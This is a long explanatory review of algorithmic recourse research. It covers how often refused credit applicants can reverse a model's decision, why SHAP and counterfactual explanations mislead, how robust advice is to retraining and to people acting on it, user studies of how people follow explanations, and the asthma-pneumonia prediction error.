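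In their small example, a lender has records of 150 people and uses two inputs: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. The most accurate model refuses people for whom both are true. The 42 people in that group can't change either input, so they can never get a loan from this lender, although 15 of them had repaid.

On three real credit datasets, between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants had no recourse, depending on the data and the type of model. Standard tools often failed to show this. DiCE, a popular program that searches for counterfactuals, returned impossible changes for 42.1% of the people whom one model refused on a dataset of home-equity loans (HELOC). For another 21.1%, it found no change although a workable one existed. For a logistic regression on the same data, about 99% of refused applicants seemed to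 have recourse under simple rules such as "this number can only rise", but adding the links between inputs showed that 22.2% had none.

The test is more trustworthy when it finds no recourse than when it finds some. It applies only indisputable constraints, and people face further obstacles in life, so anyone who cannot reach approval in the test cannot reach it in practice. When the test does find a way to approval, the person may still be unable to make the changes required. The method also needs inputs with a limited number of values, so the researchers first divided continuous inputs such as income into bands.

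### How often standard explanations name a change that works

Cheon and colleagues use the same lists of reachable inputs to score each input separately. The responsiveness score of input *j* is the share of the permitted changes to it that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{reachable changes to input } j \text{ that lead to approval}}{\text{all reachable changes to input } j}$$

In their example, a model refuses credit to a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes to his number of loans work, so number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0. A letter that mentioned only "number of loans" could lead him to pay off two of them and still be refused.

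The researchers then checked the explanations that lenders commonly produce, which list the four inputs with the highest SHAP values. The figures in the table are shares of the applicants rejected by a logistic regression.

| Dataset | No action works | Two or more inputs must change | Changing one input is enough | SHAP list includes such an input | Same, with unchangeable inputs removed first |
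|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 18.3% | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 12.0% | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the HELOC data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no input that could reverse the decision by itself, partly because 59% of the applicants had no such input. For the applicants who had one, the list included one about 55% of the time. On the German data, the SHAP lists never included one. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the region around the applicant's case. It did worse than SHAP on two of the datasets, but on the German data it named a useful input for 8.3% of applicants.

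Removing unchangeable inputs such as age before making the list helped, but most lists still included inputs that wouldn't work if changed alone. Such an input may still be part of a combination that works, just as the family that was refused housing had to deal with both its assets and its home. From a bare list of four inputs, the applicant can't tell whether changing a given input would work alone, only in combination with others, or not at all.

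For XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, Cheon and colleagues report that 53.1% of refused applicants in the HELOC data had no recourse. Kothari and colleagues report 22.3% on the same data, although the two papers' figures for the other model types agree exactly. The difference may come from how each team tuned the model. Whatever the cause, a lender has to audit the particular model it uses.

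An explanation can name the right input and still leave the applicant guessing how far to change it, or even in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model named even one input that could secure approval on its own, at every value beyond some threshold, when changed in the direction people would expect.

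A high responsiveness score doesn't mean an applicant is likely to succeed, because the score counts every permitted value equally and people don't choose values at random. The score also concerns only the model's prediction. For one applicant, having multiple credit lines scored a perfect 1, but that doesn't show whether opening another line would make the applicant safer to lend to.

### Checking changes that a language model proposes

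A language model that accurately describes SHAP values to the borrower will include any input that SHAP ranks highly, even those that can't help her. To fix this, the bank would have to give the language model the inputs that would affect the decision if changed, along with the amounts and directions of change, because better wording wouldn't be enough.

Self-generated counterfactuals need a separate check for whether people can act on them. In the heart-disease tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model could pass by changing the patient from an older man to a younger woman. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model proposes changes people can make, or that it accounts for how one change affects another.

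An evaluator can test for both. Kothari and colleagues describe a routine that checks whether a person could get from one set of inputs to another under the stated constraints. They intended it for the output of existing search programs, but it would work equally well on a change written by a language model. If the change is possible, the evaluator uses a causal model to fill in its side effects, then runs the decision system again. If the suggestion is that the borrower raise her income to £34,000, the evaluator also lowers her debt from £12,000 to £10,000. If the debt were left at £12,000, the suggestion would score 16 and look wrong, even though following it would get her the loan.

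## Whether the advice still works when the person returns

The borrower spends six months paying her debt down from £12,000 towards £8,000, the level at which the bank would have approved her on the day it refused her. The wait itself doesn't raise her score, because the bank counts only completed years in a job. The bank could still refuse her for any of four reasons. It may have trained its model on newer data. It may have retrained on almost the same data and ended up with a slightly different model. She may have reduced her debt only to £8,100. Or so many other people may have followed the same advice that low debt no longer predicts repayment as well as it did.

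Researchers measure these failures with the invalidation rate, the share of people the system refuses again even though they followed the advice. They call advice robust if it keeps working after such changes.

### New data

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made early measurements of how new data affects whether advice still works. They trained a model, computed advice for everyone it refused, and trained a second model of the same type on different data. Then they checked whether the second model would accept people who had followed the advice. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit records before and after a correction.

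The share of people who followed the advice and were still refused ranged from 0% to 100%. On the bail records, logistic regression was 94% accurate on the old data and 95% on the new, yet the second model refused 98% of the people who had followed the nearest counterfactual. With boosted decision trees, the figure was under 1%. Causal recourse, which accounts for how one input affects another, did not reliably prevent this. On the German data, it failed 96% of the time with a random forest and never with logistic regression.

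Results for the same data can also differ between studies. For logistic regression on the German records, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of nearest counterfactuals failed. With the same correction and type of model, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) found a failure rate of 46%, give or take 27 points over five repetitions, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. With about 1,000 applicants in the data, details of preparation may matter a great deal. A lender therefore has to measure its own failure rate instead of relying on a published one.

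### A different model that is just as accurate

Advice can fail even when the data hardly change. A neural network starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same records produce different networks. Equally good models can therefore disagree about individual cases, which is called *model multiplicity*.

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) measured how retraining affects advice. The researchers computed counterfactuals for one network, then trained 100 more with different random seeds and another 100 with a single record removed from the training data. The table gives invalidation rates for the advice that requires the smallest change, and for advice from a method that searches nearby for a point where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. Size is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs.

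| Dataset | Cheapest advice, one record removed | Cheapest advice, new seed | Steadier advice, new seed | Size of cheapest change | Size of steadier change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 7% | 1.33 | 3.40 |
| HELOC | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 30% | 78% | 4% | 1.56 | 3.50 |

A new model can be similar to the old one and still overturn most of the advice. Suppose the borrower's bank retrains its model and the pass mark moves from 20 to 21. Among ordinary applicants, the decision changes only for those who score between 20 and 21, perhaps three in a hundred. But advice that asks for the smallest possible change brings applicants only to a score of exactly 20, so everyone who followed it now fails. A bank that checks how often its old and new models agree will therefore learn little about whether its past advice still holds.

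A bigger change doesn't always make the advice more likely to hold. Rawal and colleagues proved that advice is more likely to fail when it requires a smaller change, but they assumed that the decision boundary shifts by a small random amount that averages zero. In the neural networks, the size of the change explained 6% or less of the variation in invalidation on five of six datasets, and 17% on the other. The values a person ends up with seem to matter more than the size of the change.

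One way to make advice more likely to keep working is to recommend changes that bring an applicant's record close to those of real people. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) found that, in almost every comparison on two credit datasets, such advice worked on other, similarly accurate models more often than advice requiring the smallest changes. But it required applicants to change more. In one dataset, the smallest-change advice often left an applicant's late payments unchanged, whereas the advice based on real records brought them close to those of correctly approved applicants, who paid their loans on time.

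### Missing the target slightly

People seldom hit a target exactly. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who needs a $500 raise and gets $499.95. To simulate such misses, they added random errors to every input, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the input's range. Across three datasets and two types of model, the nearest counterfactual failed 43–50% of the time. It lies almost on the decision boundary, so an error is about as likely to push the person back across the boundary as further past it.

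For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the failure rate is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

Here *m* is the margin by which the advice clears the pass mark, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each input, ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose only the borrower's debt is uncertain, with a standard deviation of £500. Each £1,000 of debt lowers her score by two points, so her score has a standard deviation of one point. If she aims for a debt of £8,000, she has a 50% chance of failing. Aiming for £7,360 reduces the risk to 10%, and £7,180 reduces it to 5%.

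Pawelczyk and colleagues let the applicant choose how much risk of the advice failing to accept. With that limit set at 35%, the advice failed 24–35% of the time and called for changes 1.2 to 4.8 times as large as those in the nearest counterfactual. An applicant might accept those odds if they can reapply next week for free, but probably not if they have to wait a year.

### What a safety margin costs, and who pays

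To pass even if the pass mark rises to 25, the borrower has to bring her debt down to £5,500. That means repaying £6,500 instead of £4,000, or 63% more, for protection she may not need.

Upadhyay and colleagues built a method called ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse) that works out such margins automatically. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \;\; \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x'),\,1\big) + \lambda\, c(x,x')$$

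The inner step finds the change δ to the model's weights *w*, within a permitted set Δ, that most increases the loss ℓ for the current advice *x′*. The outer step adjusts the advice to withstand that change. The loss penalises a score that falls short of approval, *c* is the size of the change asked of the applicant, and λ sets how much that size counts. These are the results for logistic regression.

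| What changed | Nearest counterfactual fails | ROAR advice fails | Size of nearest counterfactual | Size of ROAR advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: errors corrected | 46% | 6% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans: later years | 69% | 2% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Student grades: a different school | 71% | 33% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

For the business loans, robustness doubled the size of the change compared with a rival method, which found changes of 1.50 that failed 84% of the time. Robustness seems to come without a larger change only when compared with the search for the nearest counterfactual, which did badly on these loans. The rival method's changes were less than half as large as the ones that search found.

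Poor searching can also make robust advice seem to require more change from the person than it needs to. ROAR improves its answer step by step and can settle on one that is not the best. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared it with an exact method for logistic regression and similar models. If the total change in the weights has a fixed limit, the worst case is for one weight to change by the full amount while the others stay the same. The exact method therefore solves only two cases for each input, one where its weight rises and one where it falls.

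The comparison used "price", which adds the penalty for falling short under the worst-case model to the weighted size of the change. ROAR's price was 21–100% higher than the optimum on German credit and 63–2,500% higher on small-business loans, so some of the apparent price of robustness came from ROAR's search method. Because price mixes the two quantities, these percentages don't measure how much more an applicant would have to do.

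Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) raise a different objection to robust advice in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They argue that such advice steers people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate, and that these regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves. This leaves applicants from smaller groups with fewer options and widens existing disparities. They also criticise methods that prepare for every model whose weights are within some distance of the current ones. These models usually include inaccurate ones that no bank would deploy, so applicants have to protect themselves against changes that won't happen.

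The proposed remedy moves part of the burden to the bank. When it updates its system, it can train several equally accurate models and deploy one that approves more of the people who followed its past advice. Suppose 70% of the possible models would approve the borrower. A model picked at random would reject her 30% of the time. If the bank draws five at random and considers only her when choosing among them, she is rejected only if all five would reject her, about 0.2% of the time. A real bank has to choose one model for thousands of past applicants, so each of them would gain less.

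### When the advice itself changes the applicants

Even advice with a generous margin can fail if enough people take it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* illustrates this with a company that screens candidates for software engineering jobs. In the company's past data, qualified people often had a master's degree in the subject or were self-taught and very active on GitHub. Rejected candidates might therefore be told to get the degree or make more regular commits.

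The degree teaches software engineering, so earning it makes a candidate more qualified, whereas GitHub activity is an effect of skill that good programmers tend to produce. Some tools generate daily commits automatically. If many candidates use them, activity stops indicating skill and the next version of the model may give it no weight, in which case candidates who did what the company advised face a second rejection.

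The paper defines performative validity for a model retrained on a mixture of old applicants and people who followed advice. Let $\hat L(x)$ be the original decision on inputs *x*, with 1 for acceptance, and $\hat L^{m}_{\alpha}(x)$ the decision of the best possible model for a mixture in which old data have weight α. A method of giving advice is performatively valid if

$$\hat L^{m}_{\alpha}(x) \ge \hat L(x) \quad \text{for every applicant and every } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

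Training the model on people who took the advice does not cause it to reject anyone whose new inputs would have satisfied the old model.

Advice to change an effect usually breaks this condition because following it makes the effect a less reliable predictor. Suppose a candidate's GitHub activity raises her estimated chance of being qualified to the threshold of 50%, while her degree and other causes alone would suggest 30%. Among people who raised their activity only because of the advice, the activity carries no information, so the right estimate is 30%. If they make up a third of those with her profile, the retrained model gives everyone with that profile ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 30%, or about 43%, and rejects them all, including those who were active without the advice. The nearest counterfactual places people right at the threshold, so even a small share of applicants who followed the advice is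 enough to bring the estimate below it.

Acting on a cause is safer but can still fail. In one of the paper's examples, the model accepts existing degree holders, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people have little autonomy, an unrecorded trait that also affects ability. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. When they make up a fifth of the training data for a new model, that model rejects every degree holder. A method that was given the underlying equations and required a 50% chance of real improvement would not have recommended the degree to them.

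### What the theorem assumes and the simulations found

The paper proves that advice can undermine itself only if it acts on an effect, or if an effect influenced which advice the person received (or whether they received any). Avoiding both guarantees performative validity but requires a decision model that ignores effects, which may make it much less accurate. If a method only avoids acting on effects, the guarantee also requires that the unobserved influences on the person either are drawn afresh before the second decision, as a patient's mood might be, or stay the same. If they stay the same, the equations must also allow their combined influence to be worked out from the inputs, as simple linear equations with added noise do.

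All of this assumes that no hidden factor affects several variables at once, that the acceptance threshold stays fixed, and that the retrained model is the best possible one for the new data. The theorem therefore does not cover a bank that raises its threshold after a bad half-year.

The researchers then simulated rejected applicants who all followed their advice. They retrained the model on data in which these applicants made up a third, and compared the retrained and original models' acceptance rates for advice-followers. Five of the six settings are artificial, and the sixth uses real college data, with a fitted causal model, to predict first-year grades. The table shows the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

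| Setting | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

Improvement-focused recourse, which aims to change the real outcome, still worked even in the settings the theorem doesn't cover. But the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the other two methods always recommended changing the effect. The table shows how bad the damage can be when that happens, and a bank whose inputs are mostly causes of repayment should expect less damage. The fourth row also shows that changing an effect sometimes does little harm.

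### Losses for the lender, and models that settle down

Advice can hurt the lender too. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* cites a result by Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) that offering recourse typically lowers the accuracy of even the best possible classifier. For example, a bank that refuses applicants with a 10% chance of repaying is right nine times in ten. If advice raises their chance to 50% and the bank approves their loans, it is right only half the time, because repayment is now more likely but much harder to predict.

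Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that doesn't need to change when people act on its advice. They train a model, calculate how people would respond to its advice and how their inputs and real outcomes would change, retrain on the result, and repeat. If retraining no longer changes the model, it is *performatively stable*, and its advice stays the same too.

Their proof that the process settles needs a linear scoring model, a known causal graph, effort that grows with the square of the change, and a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function. People must also respond weakly enough to the advice:

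$$\kappa < \frac{\gamma}{\beta \Lambda}$$

The response strength κ is higher when acting is easier. The constants γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss, and Λ grows as changes spread further through the causal graph. With the values the researchers estimated, the proof covers κ only up to about 0.00000001, which is practically no response. In their experiments, the process also settled at strengths far above that limit. On Taiwanese credit data, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength they tried. On a partly simulated loan dataset, it settled at low strengths but not at 5, 10 or 15.

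A stable model doesn't guarantee that the advice will work for an individual. This framework has no pass mark. People try to raise their score as far as the effort is worth, and the assumptions imply that everyone receives the same advice whatever their starting point. The borrower could follow it, face an unchanged model, and still score 19.

### New model versions and new prompts

If a language model makes the decisions, the system can change without anyone at the bank or clinic retraining it. The provider releases a new version, or a member of staff edits the prompt. (Replacing a model that only writes the bank's letters leaves its decisions alone.)

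In *Judged in Company*, a small share of decisions changed with the wording, which gives some idea of the risk. As with the bank's shifted pass mark, the risk may well be greater for someone who has followed advice, because advice tends to put people close to the boundary, while that share covers all cases, including clear ones.

The overshooting self-generated counterfactuals that Mayne and colleagues found have an unexpected advantage when the model is updated. A change that goes far past the boundary would probably also satisfy the next version, whereas one that only just flips the decision leaves no margin if the boundary moves. A clinician who has found that the boundary lies between 125 and 126 should therefore treat it as a property of one model version and one prompt, and record both.

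Before switching to a new model or prompt, a bank can check how many people would be refused even if they followed its earlier advice. It saves each piece of advice as a complete set of altered inputs, together with the promised decision. It then runs every saved case through the new version and counts the refusals, repeating each case if the decisions vary from run to run. With the results, it can choose a different candidate model, warn the people affected while they still have time to change course, or approve them under the old terms.

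## How people choose and carry out actions after an explanation

A bank can confirm that its advice would still reverse a refusal, but this helps only the applicants who follow the advice. In experiments, people read advice into explanations that contain none, prefer changes that are larger by the usual distance measures, and alter instructions that would have worked. Most of these experiments use computed explanations or ones written by the researchers, and the participants either imagine a refusal or advise an invented person.

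### Advice that the explanation did not contain

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at three explanations of why a neural network had given a customer called Alex a score of 31 when he asked for a higher card limit. The explanations were a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, one for each input, showing how the score would change if only that input changed. The researchers asked which inputs had affected the score most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that value rose, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

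The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but rarely concluded that it lacked the information needed to answer a question. Four of the nine used the SHAP chart to work out how the score would respond if an input rose. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them. But an input can count against someone because it is too high, as debt does at the borrower's bank. Seven people assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important causes of the original score, but an input may be there only because a small change to it is enough.

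*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a similar error with charts that show only how much a model relies on each input. Participants understood these charts better than counterfactual explanations, but they also used them to infer whether an input had raised or lowered a particular prediction.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When Xuan and colleagues showed participants all three side by side, they tended to rely on a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. The researchers also tried a chatbot that used a language model to pick the right computed explanation for each question. It supplied the missing information, but participants often kept their original misreading. A revised chatbot first told people why the explanation they were looking at couldn't answer their question, then gave them one that could. In an online study with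 316 participants, the revised chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study did not test whether they would then act differently.

A counterfactual that gives a range may also be easier to understand than one that gives a single value. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared the two in a study of 252 people recruited online. Ranges significantly improved participants' measured and self-rated understanding of the decision system and their confidence in their answers. A range would have helped the credit applicant described earlier, whom the model would have approved if he used 66% of his available credit but not 55%.

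Evidence from another task is weaker. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Those who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, while those who saw single-value counterfactuals did not (*p* = 0.079). The paper concludes that ranges are superior but reports no significant difference between the types of explanation. Ranges also did not help people predict the model's estimates. Men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, and differences in age, education and experience with AI did not account for this.

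### Mistaking a sign of success for a cause

A counterfactual about a model can change what people believe about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment.

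Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change "with the hope of increasing his salary". They also rated how strongly they expected people with that characteristic to earn more. The counterfactuals raised the recommendations above those of both other groups (*p* < 0.001), but they did not raise expectations about earnings above those of the group who saw only the prediction. People therefore became more willing to recommend renting a penthouse as a way to get a higher salary, without coming to think that penthouses were a better sign of one.

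The effect was small, with group membership explaining about 3% of the variation in ratings. It did not appear for getting a degree or changing sector, which people already recommended strongly. Tešić and Hahn expect an effect at least as large in topics people know less about, but they tested only salary.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, half read a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Among those who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered the recommendations (*p* = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction, which was still significantly higher than among people who had heard nothing about an AI system. Participants saw the note again just before they answered, so a borrower who reads a warning in a letter and acts on the advice six months later may benefit less from the warning.

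### Whether people want the smallest change

Researchers usually look for the nearest counterfactual because they assume people will find it easiest to accept and carry out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The participants submitted their real details for an imaginary application. Two weeks later, they received a refusal and five plans for getting approved, each based on the profile of someone with a higher income. The plans changed between one and 14 items, such as job position, working hours or education.

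Participants rated each plan on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Across 1,738 ratings, neither the number of changes nor their total size was related to how reasonable people found the explanation. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off.

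Some people distrusted a plan because it required so little change. One participant, who could supposedly have got the loan by working from home for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, commented "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating. Another participant gave the highest rating to an explanation whose plan involved rising from ordinary employee to company president.

The sceptics were right, because the experimenters refused everyone under a hidden rule that the loan could not exceed a quarter of annual income, and they left income out of the plans. A plan would therefore have led to approval only if following it also raised the person's income enough. The experiment shows how people judge the size of a proposed change, but they may have doubted the small changes because the advice was bad.

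Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that distance predicts people's choices much better when it reflects what each person finds difficult. They used

$$d_w(x,x') = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

where *w*ᵢ is how hard the person finds it to change input *i*. Suppose debts at the borrower's bank span £40,000 and incomes span £80,000. Cutting her debt by £4,000 and raising her income by £8,000 then both have an unweighted distance of 0.1. If she finds income three times as hard to change, the raise has a distance of 0.3 and the debt plan is clearly better for her.

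In a pilot study, 20 people chose between pairs of plans for getting a loan. One plan in each pair had the smaller unweighted distance, and the other had the smaller distance under weights that the researchers had set for everyone. People picked the first kind 64% of the time. The second kind did worse because people disagreed about which changes were hard. One participant ranked asking for a smaller loan as the easiest change, and another ranked it as the hardest.

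The main study estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from 25 such choices. In a second session, each person chose between a plan that was nearer by the ordinary measure and one that was nearer by their own weights. On average, they chose the plan nearer by their own weights 80% of the time.

People also had limits beyond which they refused a change. One participant would not consider any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. To find these limits, the interviewers made one plan more and more demanding until the participant switched to the other plan or rejected both. The researchers judged that both plans had been acceptable in only 32 of 369 comparisons. Their method correctly predicted the choice from the person's own weights in 27 of those 32, but they had developed it from the same data, so it needs testing on new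 people.

The applicant has to supply both the limits and the weights. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), summarising earlier user studies, reports that people are more satisfied when they can state their preferences, but that they don't consistently react better to advice that matches those preferences.

### Being told what to do

The borrower might prefer a letter telling her how to reduce her debt. Singh and colleagues tested this with 54 people who took the role of a loan officer and ranked three explanations in each of 15 scenarios. The first gave only the counterfactual, such as the income needed. The second added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as finding ways to reduce total debt.

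The specific action came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the general one in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. The ranking depended on the subject. When a customer's income was too low, many participants preferred the plain counterfactual because they found it condescending to tell him to get a promotion or a second job. Participants also tended to choose it when the loan had been approved, because it showed customers how close they had come to being refused. Participants were imagining themselves in the bank's position, and a refused customer might find the same suggestion more useful or more insulting.

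### Carrying out a plan in a simulated reapplication

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) measured whether people's plans succeeded. Participants acted as career counsellors for students an employer had rejected for an internship. Students had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses for a student, each worth one more star, and a scoring model then decided the student's new application.

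The student also needed the internship quickly because she was struggling to pay her rent. Neither the scoring model nor the explanation accounted for this urgency or for when the courses ran. In half the tasks of the first experiment, the student could finish the exact courses in the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two. Participants earned a larger bonus for faster success.

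The first experiment compared a counterfactual, which showed the stars of a successful application, with a ranked list of the three most important skills. The second compared the list with a bar chart of the skills' weights, and the third compared it with two counterfactuals. Each analysis included 100 to 102 people, who all saw both kinds of explanation. The table gives averages, with those for the ranked list in brackets. The semester figures include only successful applications.

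| Explanation compared with the list | Applications accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable conflicted | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.90 (2.47) | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.62 (2.52) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.95 (2.36) | 75% |

A single counterfactual was no better than the list at getting students accepted, and it made them wait longer when the timetable conflicted. Every successful plan took two or three semesters. In the conflict case, plans made with the counterfactual averaged 2.90 semesters, so about nine in ten took three, compared with about half for the list. The effect was large (|*r*| = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). Most people given the counterfactual copied it, whereas those given the list looked for other courses that were available sooner. When the timetable did not conflict,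 the counterfactual was slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points, also a large effect. They saved time when only one of the two suited the timetable (2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for the list) and made no significant difference when both did. When neither did, they led to the longest waits of all. In every experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative to the ranked list, so asking people which explanation they prefer would not have revealed the list's advantage.

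The counterfactual was always correct, so anyone who followed it exactly would have succeeded. More than a fifth of applications still failed because participants had changed the plan. Some skipped courses to save a semester and guessed which other skills would make up for them. A valid explanation can fail when the reader has a good reason to depart from it but cannot check the alternative. Letting applicants test their own plans on the scoring system would solve this, although a lender may worry that it would reveal too much about the system.

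Conditions in this experiment favored the ranked list more than lending would, because students could improve every skill, more stars always helped, and the ranking came from the scoring model's true weights. Cheon and colleagues found that SHAP lists for refused credit applicants often contain no item that would reverse the decision by itself. The experiment is good evidence that a single counterfactual can be too narrow, but weak evidence that the lists lenders send are a good replacement.

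### What happens to real applicants

Few methods for producing counterfactuals have been tested with users at all. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a survey by Keane and colleagues of more than 100 methods, only 21% of which had been tested with users.

One experiment took place in a working public service, but it studied staff rather than jobseekers. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors at an employment service a model that predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw SHAP explanations. They made worse decisions when the explanation showed a factor they already held a conflicting belief about. Wan and colleagues argue that such a factor draws attention away from other relevant information. A recruiter who disagrees with a chart about employment gaps might likewise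 focus on the gap and overlook the rest of the application.

None of these studies measured what happened after people acted on a language model's explanation of its own decision. None followed real applicants who were refused, took the advice and applied again. How often such advice works in practice is therefore unknown.

The experiments can't fill this gap. Participants who rated a plan seven out of seven didn't have to carry it out, for example by spending six months paying off a debt. In the internship task, participants completed a semester's course with a click, nobody failed it or ran out of money, and the scoring model never changed. Self-explanations might also affect people differently from charts and lists, since a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and sound confident. Participants in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but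 they only predicted its answers and had nothing at stake.

A lender could measure the effect of advice by randomly choosing which refused applicants receive it along with the reasons the lender must give everyone. It would need to follow all of them, including those who never reapply. Suppose 1,000 people receive the advice, 300 try to follow it, 100 reapply and 80 are approved. The success rate is 80% among those who reapplied but 8% among those who received the advice. If 50 of another 1,000 people who received no advice were later approved too, the advice produced only 30 extra approvals, or 3 per 100 people advised. The lender would then have to wait to see whether those borrowers repaid.

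## Medical decisions based on a model's stated reasons

Clinicians can use a model's reasons to judge whether to accept its recommendation or override it. They can also treat a factor cited in the model's explanation, as the clinician did when prescribing a blood-pressure drug for the 60-year-old man. Patients who ask a chatbot about their test results may use its reasons in either way. An explanation that helps a clinician spot a bad recommendation can still mislead them about what to treat.

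### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of the other patients.

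Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care cuts the 20% to 8%. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and everyone else gets ordinary care, the records show

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 8\%, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{no asthma}) = 10\%$$

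A model trained on these records correctly predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. But to decide who can safely do without intensive care, the hospital needs a different number:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \mathrm{do}(\text{ordinary care})) = 20\%$$

If the hospital relied on the prediction and stopped sending these patients to intensive care, it would remove the treatment that had made the prediction true.

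*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) traces the error to the choice of target. The models learned to predict whether patients died, but the doctors needed to know what the risk of death would be if all patients received the same quality of care. More records of the same kind would not help in the invented hospital, because none would describe a patient with asthma who got ordinary care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls such a model suitable for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

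Suppose a model of this kind accurately explained that it had rated a patient low-risk partly because she has asthma. A doctor deciding whether to admit her would have an obvious reason to override it. The 1990s researchers caught the error in a similar way, by reading the rules of the system that had learned it. Their neural networks were more accurate (on one dataset, an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression), but nobody could see which other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a visible weight that people could correct.

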